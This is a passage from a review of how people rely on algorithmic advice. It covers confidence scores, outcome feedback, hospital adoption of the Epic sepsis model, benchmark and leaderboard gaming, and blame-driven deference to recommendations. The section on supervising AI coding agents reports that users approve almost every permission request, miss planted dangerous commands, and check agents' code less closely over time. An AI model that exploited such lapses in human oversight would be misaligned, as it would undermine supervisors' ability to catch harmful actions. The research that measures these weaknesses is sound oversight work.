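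| Adherence rate | no detectable effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching after a disagreement | no detectable effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no detectable effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not lead them to follow the predictions more often. The pattern was similar before participants received feedback, with weak signs that confidence also affected reliance. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that participants anchored on the score because they had to state their belief on the same scale from 0 to 1. They also suggest that people may follow a prediction only when their belief that it is right passes some threshold, so a stronger belief would not always change their decision.

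People who ignored the confidence scores may not have lost much. For three of the four models, the scores were only weakly correlated with whether a prediction was right (0.18 to 0.28). Participants who saw scores above 0.8 from a model that was right 55% of the time had good reason to discount them.

The experiment also doesn't show that confidence scores are useless for judging individual cases, because each participant saw either only low scores or only high ones. A display with scores from 0.5 to 1 would give people a much clearer reason to check some predictions more carefully than others. Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier work in which people trusted a model more on its high-confidence predictions.

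### Outcome feedback and explanations

A display can also explain a prediction by listing the factors that influenced it. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared such explanations with outcome feedback, which tells people the actual result after each case. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 and 711 online participants. Participants estimated the chance that each of 12 speed-dating couples wanted a second date, then went through the couples again with an AI system's estimates and could revise their own. The first two couples were for practice.

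Some participants saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the system's output in general, some saw one for the particular couple, and some saw neither. Half of each group also learned the true outcome after each revised estimate.

Feedback increased the weight people gave the AI system's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller effect that was not consistent between the experiments, and neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect on accuracy. The AI system's estimates reduced people's average error by 14.6% without feedback or explanations and by 18.5% with feedback alone. The improvement from feedback was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

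Feedback does not seem to have made people better at recognising bad advice. Among participants who saw no explanations, the revised estimate was worse than the original in 21% of cases without feedback and 23% with it. Feedback increased both the gains from helpful revisions and the losses from harmful ones. This would happen if people simply moved further toward the system's estimate each time. They still gained on average, because the system was more accurate than they were.

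People with feedback relied on the system more even though they saw its individual errors, unlike the forecasters in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. This makes it more likely that the aversion in those studies came partly from having to commit to one source for a whole round. Aversion did appear briefly when following an estimate had made people's own answers worse, and they then gave the next estimate less weight.

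Ahn and colleagues tested only one style of explanation, so another style might work better. They also point out that feedback is often impossible to provide in time, for example when a system predicts someone's risk of developing a disease.

### How a better algorithm can reduce checking

A display that reports good performance gives people a reason to check less. In the simple model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a worker can follow the algorithm or make the effort to examine the case. A worker who would accept a 10% risk of error to avoid that effort examines a case only when the algorithm's chance of being wrong is above 10%. A more precise algorithm leaves fewer such cases, so the worker checks less and misses the errors that remain. Overall accuracy can then fall as the algorithm improves.

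This conclusion depends on how accurate the worker is. In the model, a worker who examines a case always gets it right, so if the algorithm is useless, the worker examines every case and makes perfect decisions. Dell'Acqua notes that the tension remains if effort improves accuracy without guaranteeing it, but checking helps much less when the worker is often wrong.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and chose whom to interview on mathematical ability alone. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked without an algorithm or with one that was about 75%, 85% or more than 99% accurate, and their instructions gave its accuracy. They practised on the first 12 applications and received a bonus for accuracy. The table gives results for the other 32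 applications, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters followed the 85% algorithm about 21 percentage points more often than the 75% one and spent much less time on each application. But with the 85% algorithm, they spent about as much time and opened about as many sections per application as they did without an algorithm. So the clearest change in effort is that the weaker algorithm made recruiters slow down.

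The evidence that the weaker algorithm led to better decisions is thin. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is larger on a second measure, which also rewards recruiters for being confident when right and unsure when wrong, but it is only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the analysis). Recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI. But Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that they made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none.

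Recruiters with the 85% accurate algorithm scored 74%, but they would have scored 85% if they had always followed it. Recruiters with an almost perfect algorithm were still wrong on 15% of applications. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, both groups relied on their algorithm too little.

Losing people's attention does more harm when they know something the algorithm doesn't. The experiment provides slight evidence of this. Recruiters with more experience gained about 3 points from the 75% algorithm, while those with less experience gained almost nothing. But experienced recruiters also gained less from the nearly perfect algorithm, probably because they overrode it more often. An employer would need to know how often its staff are right when they override the algorithm before deciding to keep them more involved.

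### Displays for supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands until a program works. Its supervisor may see a request for permission before each step, a record of the steps so far, or only the finished work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but attentive users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. Users may also reject plans more often because plans involve more matters of preference.

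Planting a known error is a better test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests, although people who reached that point may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Still, showing users dozens of approval requests seems a poor way to catch a rare danger.

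Experienced users often stop approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study of the same agent, in which new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching for trouble. These figures don't measure whether they interrupt at the right moments, so it's unclear whether the change makes them better supervisors.

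To monitor an AI agent, people need a display that makes problems visible. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when an agent's interface listed all its steps with summaries in between. One reason approval is so demanding, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is that a supervisor must remember the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions while judging the next one, and current interfaces do little to help.

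Newer tools are designed to make agents' work easier to follow. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for watching and redirecting several long-running agents at once. A small user study suggests that it helps people see what the agents are doing, but how well people can use it to redirect agents during live work remains untested.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed real supervisors of an AI learning assistant for three months, but only eight of them.

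The largest set of real decisions comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people judged code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

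Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to the agents' work and inspected it less. They argue that people whose trust had risen for good reason would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would find fewer faults, so they would approve more and comment less even if they read every line. All four main agents in the study received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. They found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation. However, reviewers may also have learned to give the agents more suitable tasks.

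One proposed dashboard would show reviewers how their approval rate is changing alongside the defects later found in the code they approved. The defect data would help show why the rate is changing.

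## How organisations choose algorithms by their scores

An organisation usually buys an algorithm before its staff have seen any of its outputs. The buyer starts with the seller's accuracy figures, may run a pilot or test the algorithm on the organisation's own cases, and then decides how much authority to give it. Much of the evidence on this process comes from hospitals, because researchers have watched them choose algorithms, surveyed them, and checked sellers' figures against patients' records.

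### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

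In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis but raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

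Part of the gap probably came from how Epic built and tested the model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so flagging that patient improves the AUC without telling the doctor anything new. They also mention that Epic had compared the model's scores with nonclinical labels instead of clinical criteria for sepsis.

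Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but the model would then have missed even more septic patients. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals had little else to tune because the first version had fixed coefficients.

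The Michigan result predicted performance at other hospitals no better than Epic's did. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Epic's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, and this time the results supported the company's figures. The table shows the results when each health system's threshold is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

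| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a higher share of its alarms were false than at Oregon or Emory because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases.

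The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases in advance (0.6 × 0.7). Doctors may well recognise many of the excluded patients without the model.

The second version did better than the first at all four systems, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Its measured accuracy may also be too high because the hospitals were already using the alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis.

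### What a pilot can reveal

The Michigan researchers tested a model that hospitals were already using, but a pilot lets a buyer find problems earlier. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how the radiology department of a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools. Most of the 23 managers they followed were radiologists. The managers started with the tools' reported AUCs, which radiologists have long used to judge equipment, and looked for scores close to 1.

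All five tools had impressive scores but disappointed the managers in pilots. A tool for finding cancer on mammograms had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists achieved. Another, which estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, scored 0.989. One manager called a tool's outlines of brain tumours "atrocious" because they included irrelevant tissue and missed important parts of the tumour.

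The managers then examined the labels, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. For most of the tools, the labels were at least partly radiologists' opinions, and radiologists often disagree. When assessing bone age, they use different reference atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. A high AUC can therefore mean that a tool agrees with a few experts, whether or not they are right.

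The labels also left out much of how radiologists work. Radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. But the radiologists who read mammograms for that tool's developers saw only the current image, to make the comparison with the AI fair. The tool's reported advantage was therefore probably over radiologists who lacked information they would normally have. The tool for breast ultrasound used two cropped images and ignored the patient's clinical history.

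Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the scores measured experts' "know-what", the answers they give, but missed their "know-how", the methods that help them reach a sound judgment when the answer is uncertain. This plausibly explains the disappointing pilots, but the pilot results aren't enough to confirm it, because different patients or scanners could also have made the tools less accurate. In most cases, managers also compared the tools' outputs with the opinions of just one or two of their own radiologists, who may have been wrong.

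The managers still went ahead with three of the five tools. They thought their existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed twould improve on it, and they took a similar view of their method of assessing bone age. They accepted some false alarms from the third tool, which moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue, because a radiologist would still read every image. They could not tell whether the two breast cancer tools would bring any benefit, and the ultrasound one seemed likely to slow radiologists down.

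In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise buyers to look beyond performance reports and find out what a tool's labels are based on.

### How many hospitals test their models

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

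*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) has the newest figures on testing. In the 2024 survey it analyses, 82% of hospitals with predictive models tested for accuracy and 74% for bias. These figures are much higher than Nong and colleagues' for 2023, probably in part because they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Nong and colleagues probably counted only hospitals that tested all or most of theirs, since their percentages are close to those Chang and colleagues give for that group in 2023.

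| Type of test | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring once in use | not asked | 58% | 79% |

Even the stricter figures may be too favourable. About half the hospitals answered the 2024 survey, usually through one executive, and 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy. The survey didn't measure the quality of the tests, so a hospital that checked 50 patients would count the same as one that checked 50,000.

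MedTech Dive reports that in the 2023 data, hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test models locally. A hospital that buys a model knows less about how it works, so it has more reason to test it, but it may not have the staff.

Many hospitals may not choose algorithms by their scores at all, because a model that comes with their existing software is easy to switch on, whatever its AUC. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using the leading records supplier had predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found a gap of 21 percentage points in the 2025 survey after accounting for differences such as size and finances.

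US hospitals are also about to lose guaranteed access to information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified records software has had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). In October 2026, the federal office for health IT finalised a rule that removes this requirement from around the end of the year (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Hospitals can still ask suppliers for the same facts, but a small hospital has little power to insist.

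### Deciding who has authority

After testing an algorithm, an organisation has to decide whether the algorithm should advise staff or make the decision itself. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents a model of this choice in which authority affects how hard people work.

In the model, an organisation has to pick a project, and an employee and an AI can each investigate the options. The best project for the organisation is worth 1 to it. The employee prefers a different project, which is worth α to the organisation, where α is at most 1. A high α means the employee's interests are closely aligned with the organisation's. The employee gains *b* from their own favourite and β*b* from the organisation's, where β is also at most 1.

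The employee chooses an effort level *e*, which is the probability of discovering what the projects are worth. More effort lowers the employee's payoff. The AI discovers the same information with probability *E*, without lowering anyone's payoff. Whichever lacks authority passes its information to the other. If neither discovers anything, the organisation does nothing and gets 0, because choosing a project blindly is too risky.

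If the employee has authority, they pick their favourite project when they have found it and otherwise accept the AI's recommendation, so the organisation can expect *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*. If the AI has authority, the organisation gets its best project whenever the AI finds it and otherwise relies on the employee, so it can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

For a given level of effort, the organisation always does at least as well with the AI in charge, but the employee then has less reason to make an effort. When the employee has authority, they gain *b* if they find their favourite, but they could have expected *E*β*b* from the AI's recommendation anyway, so the benefit of succeeding is (1 − *E*β)*b*. When the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only if the AI fails, so the benefit is (1 − *E*)*b*, which is never larger than (1 − *E*β)*b* and shrinks as the AI improves.

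In an invented example, the employee's favourite is worth 0.9 to the organisation (α = 0.9), but the organisation's favourite is worth only 0.2 to the employee (β = 0.2). If *b* is 1 and effort *e* reduces the employee's payoff by *e*²/2, the employee's best effort is 1 − 0.2*E* with authority and 1 − *E* without it.

| AI's chance of success (*E*) | Effort, employee in charge | Organisation's payoff | Effort, AI in charge | Organisation's payoff |
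| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The organisation should leave the employee in charge when the AI succeeds 80% of the time, but not when it succeeds 95% of the time. Athey and colleagues prove that the AI should always have authority if *E* is at least α, because even an employee who never failed would then be worth no more to the organisation than the AI alone.

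The organisation in the example would also be better off with no AI than with one that succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. This depends on the employee being extremely good without help. If the employee succeeded only 80% of the time alone, the organisation would get 0.72 without an AI and 0.79 with advice from the 50% AI.

Athey and colleagues describe four kinds of AI that an organisation might want. A "replacement" AI is good enough to take over, while an "augmentation" AI advises a person who keeps working hard. An "unreliable" AI has authority, but the organisation deliberately limits its capability so that people keep looking for what it misses. An "antagonistic" AI advises people but is biased towards options they dislike, which gives them a reason to find a better one themselves.

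Weakening an algorithm seems a poor idea in medicine, where the extra errors would harm patients. Athey and colleagues leave out other ways to maintain people's effort, such as paying them for it or testing them with planted errors. Evidence for the effect is also limited. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on each application when they had a better algorithm, but there was little sign that their decisions got worse.

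A buyer can't simply put an accuracy figure into these formulas. They come from a model in which the AI either finds the right answer or reports that it has found nothing, and everyone knows how often it succeeds. But a sepsis algorithm can be wrong without warning, and hospitals that relied on Epic's first figures misjudged how good its algorithm was. An organisation that overestimates *E* may give an algorithm authority too early, and its staff may then stop doing the work that would have revealed the mistake.

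### When the score becomes a target

If buyers choose by score, developers have a reason to raise the score whether or not the product improves. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

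Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding people for a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that is not. Suppose a developer puts effort *x* into raising a test score and effort *y* into making the product useful in ways the test doesn't cover. The developer cares about both and gets a benefit of *m* from each unit of effort on either. Buyers add a reward *r* for each unit of *x*.

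The cost of effort is *x*²/2 + *y*²/2 + *kxy*. When *k* is between 0 and 1, the last term means that work on one task makes extra work on the other more costly, for example because the team has only so many hours. The developer increases each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

*x* + *ky* = *m* + *r*

*y* + *kx* = *m*

Solving the two equations gives:

*x* = [*m*(1 − *k*) + *r*] / (1 − *k*²)

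*y* = [*m*(1 − *k*) − *kr*] / (1 − *k*²)

The reward *r* raises the measured work *x* and lowers the unmeasured work *y*. For example, with *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, a developer with no reward puts 0.67 into each task. With a reward of 0.5, the developer puts 1.33 into measured work and 0.33 into unmeasured work, and with a reward of 1, 2 and 0. The product becomes less valuable overall if a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than 1/*k* times a unit of measured work, or twice as much in this example.

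Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured work is important enough, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus for the measured work. But this depends on whether the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured work. In some cases it has no effect on that work, and in others it increases both kinds of effort. A score is therefore safer to reward when the easiest way to raise it is to make the product more useful.

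### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

A score can mislead even if nobody is trying to game it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

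The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. A buyer who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed this disparity.

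This is an extreme case of the multitask problem. Training adjusts a model only to reduce errors on its label, whereas a developer might also care about the unmeasured task. When the label is cost, the model can identify health needs only as far as they match costs.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% when the label was cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since patients with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illness, but it was much closer to what the health systems wanted to know.

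### Selective submission to a chatbot leaderboard

Buyers of language models often can't use a simple accuracy figure, because many requests have no single correct answer. One alternative is to ask people which answers they prefer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, a user enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model, taking into account the strength of its opponents. On Arena's scale, a 38-point lead means voters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 55% of the time.

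Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score on its leaderboard. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and based the count on Arena's own data.

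A company that publishes only the best score among several versions of a model inflates that score, even if the versions are identical. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so some versions will score higher by chance, and the company picks the highest. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

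That difference is well within the margins of error, which are about 20 points either way. If scores vary this much by chance, the best of 10 identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differed in quality, but they report the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another.

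When the versions really differ, some of the gain is real, because voters prefer the winner. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Choosing between candidates by testing them is a normal part of development, but buyers see a score without knowing how many attempts it took, and companies that submit only one version look worse by comparison. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions.

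They also tested what happens when developers train a model for the leaderboard. They kept the total amount of training fixed and replaced some of the data with conversations from Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena rankings rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. This is similar to what Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, except that performance on the other tasks mostly failed to improve instead of getting worse.

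Keeping the test questions secret makes this kind of training harder. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts Arena with leaderboards whose owners write the questions privately, such as Scale AI's. A buyer then has to trust the owner to choose suitable questions and treat every developer fairly.

### How buyers of language models use benchmarks

There is little direct evidence on how much these rankings influence purchases. Andreessen Horowitz (2025), a venture capital firm, interviewed and surveyed technology executives for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. The executives increasingly used outside rankings, such as Arena, to narrow their options first, then relied on their own test cases and their developers' feedback. This is a sensible way to use a ranking, but the evidence is limited because the firm has invested in Arena and its sample consists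 of large companies.

Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024, and that 85% of those hospitals used tools from suppliers other than their records vendor. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. Richwine and colleagues did not report how many hospitals had tested these tools. Votes on chatbot answers are a poor guide to how well a tool writes these notes, since a note can read well and still leave out a drug allergy.

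A buyer's own test also needs enough cases. Suppose one model gets 90% of 200 past documents right and another gets 86%. If each model worked on a different set of 200, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be luck. With 2,000 documents each, the standard error would be about 1 point, and the lead would be convincing. Testing both models on the same documents usually makes the comparison more precise, because neither can benefit from an easier set.

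### The case for using imperfect scores

Despite these problems, ignoring scores would usually be worse. Buyers would have to rely on sales demonstrations, reputation or whatever comes with their existing software, all of which suppliers can influence at least as easily. Scores also let researchers discover the weakness of Epic's first model, when they calculated the same kind of score on other patients.

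The evidence for using an imperfect algorithm to decide individual cases is stronger. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with predictions from formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

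These studies compared how well people and formulas predicted a given outcome, so they can't show whether it was the right outcome to predict. An algorithm could forecast costs better than doctors and still select the wrong patients for extra care. The comparison also depends on how good the experts are at the task, which is why the radiology managers were willing to accept a flawed tool for measuring tumours.

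An algorithm that raises many false alarms may still improve on what people do without it. When Epic's second model correctly flagged patients before they developed sepsis, the warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test whether the earlier warnings saved lives.

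## Why disagreeing with an algorithm can be costly

People may follow an algorithm because they learn something from its output, because checking it takes effort, or because others will blame them if they reject it and turn out to be wrong. The experiments described so far mostly concern information and effort. But blame can lead even someone who has examined a case carefully and thinks the algorithm is wrong to follow it anyway. This is a form of defensive decision-making, in which people choose the option that is easiest to justify afterwards over the one they think is best.

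### A model of the penalty

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022, revised 2024) models a judge who must release a defendant before trial or detain them. Detaining someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime causes society a loss of c_I. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear causes a loss of c_II. Correct decisions cause no loss.

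Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the risk that the defendant will offend or fail to appear, given everything the judge knows, including what the judge learns from the recommendation. The expected cost of release is *p* × c_II, and the expected cost of detention is (1 − *p*) × c_I. Release is the better choice when *p* × c_II is at most (1 − *p*) × c_I, or equivalently when *p* is at most c_I / (c_I + c_II).

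The judge also faces a personal penalty, but only for errors made by departing from the algorithm's recommendation. The penalty is Δ_II if the algorithm recommends detention and the judge releases someone who then offends, and Δ_I if the algorithm recommends release and the judge detains someone who would not have offended. Adding these penalties to the two expected costs gives a different threshold for each recommendation.

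| Recommendation | The judge releases if the risk is at most |
| --- | --- |
| None | c_I / (c_I + c_II) |
| Detain | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) |
| Release | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) |

In an invented example, c_I is 1, c_II is 3 and Δ_II is 6. If only the social losses counted, the judge should release anyone with a risk of up to 25%. When the algorithm recommends detention, the judge releases only people with a risk of up to 10%. For someone with a risk of 15%, the expected social loss is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 from release and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 from detention, so release is better for society. But the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.15 × (3 + 6) = 1.35, so the judge detains. The expected social loss is then nearly twice what it would be under release, even though the judge has estimated the risk correctly and agrees with society about how bad each error is.

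The 15% estimate already includes what the judge learned from the recommendation. A judge who first estimated the risk at 8% might reasonably raise that estimate to 15% after seeing "detain". Information explains the higher estimate, while blame explains the decision to detain at 15%. An observer who sees only the decision can't separate the two effects.

The penalty distorts decisions most when the judge is uncertain. A judge who is sure that a defendant is harmless expects no penalty and releases them, however large Δ_II is. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties never reduce adherence and never improve decisions. They also prove that a recommendation can be worse than no recommendation. In the example, if the judge would have estimated 15% without the algorithm, the recommendation's only effect is to raise the expected loss from 0.45 to 0.85.

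They also consider a flat cost *d* for every override, right or wrong, which could represent the effort of filling in a form. When the algorithm recommends detention, the threshold is (c_I − *d*) / (c_I + c_II), so a flat cost of 0.6 would produce the same 10% threshold as the penalty of 6. If *d* were above 1, the judge would detain even someone they knew to be harmless.

### Where the penalty comes from

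Some of the penalty for overriding an algorithm comes from institutions. A doctor defending a malpractice suit has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is harder if an algorithm recommended something else. People who review a judge's reasoning may know how the case ended, which the judge did not know when deciding. A hiring manager can explain a bad hire more easily if every assessment was favourable. If overrides that end badly tend to trigger audits, people may also follow recommendations to avoid one. An employer can add to the pressure by setting a target for how often staff follow the algorithm.

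These penalties are usually lopsided. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a mistake is visible only after a lenient choice, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Δ_II is therefore likely to be much larger than Δ_I. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the low bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment.

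The penalty may also come from the judge's own psychology. Prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, holds that people compare outcomes with a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. If the reference point is what would have happened under the recommendation, and a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain, then Δ_I is (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II is (λ − 1) × c_II. The penalty of 6 in the example corresponds to a λ of 3. A judge with this kind of loss aversion would feel the penalty even if nobody else ever learned what the algorithm had recommended, so a promise not to audit overrides would not remove it.

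### Recommending detention less often, or staying silent

McLaughlin and Spiess propose redesigning the recommendations to reduce the harm. If judges overreact to "detain", the algorithm should recommend release for more borderline defendants.

They illustrate this with a simple case. The judge and the algorithm each see a separate signal, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two signals add up to 1 or more. The table shows the average social loss per defendant, calculated from their formulas using the costs from the example above (1, 3 and 6, with Δ_I at zero).

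| What the judge receives | Loss without a penalty | Loss with a penalty of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| "Detain" if the algorithm's signal is above 0.50, otherwise "release" | 0.188 | 0.199 |
| "Detain" if the signal is above 0.53, otherwise "release" | 0.188 | 0.198 |
| "Detain", "release" or "don't know", with the best thresholds | 0.125 | 0.130 |

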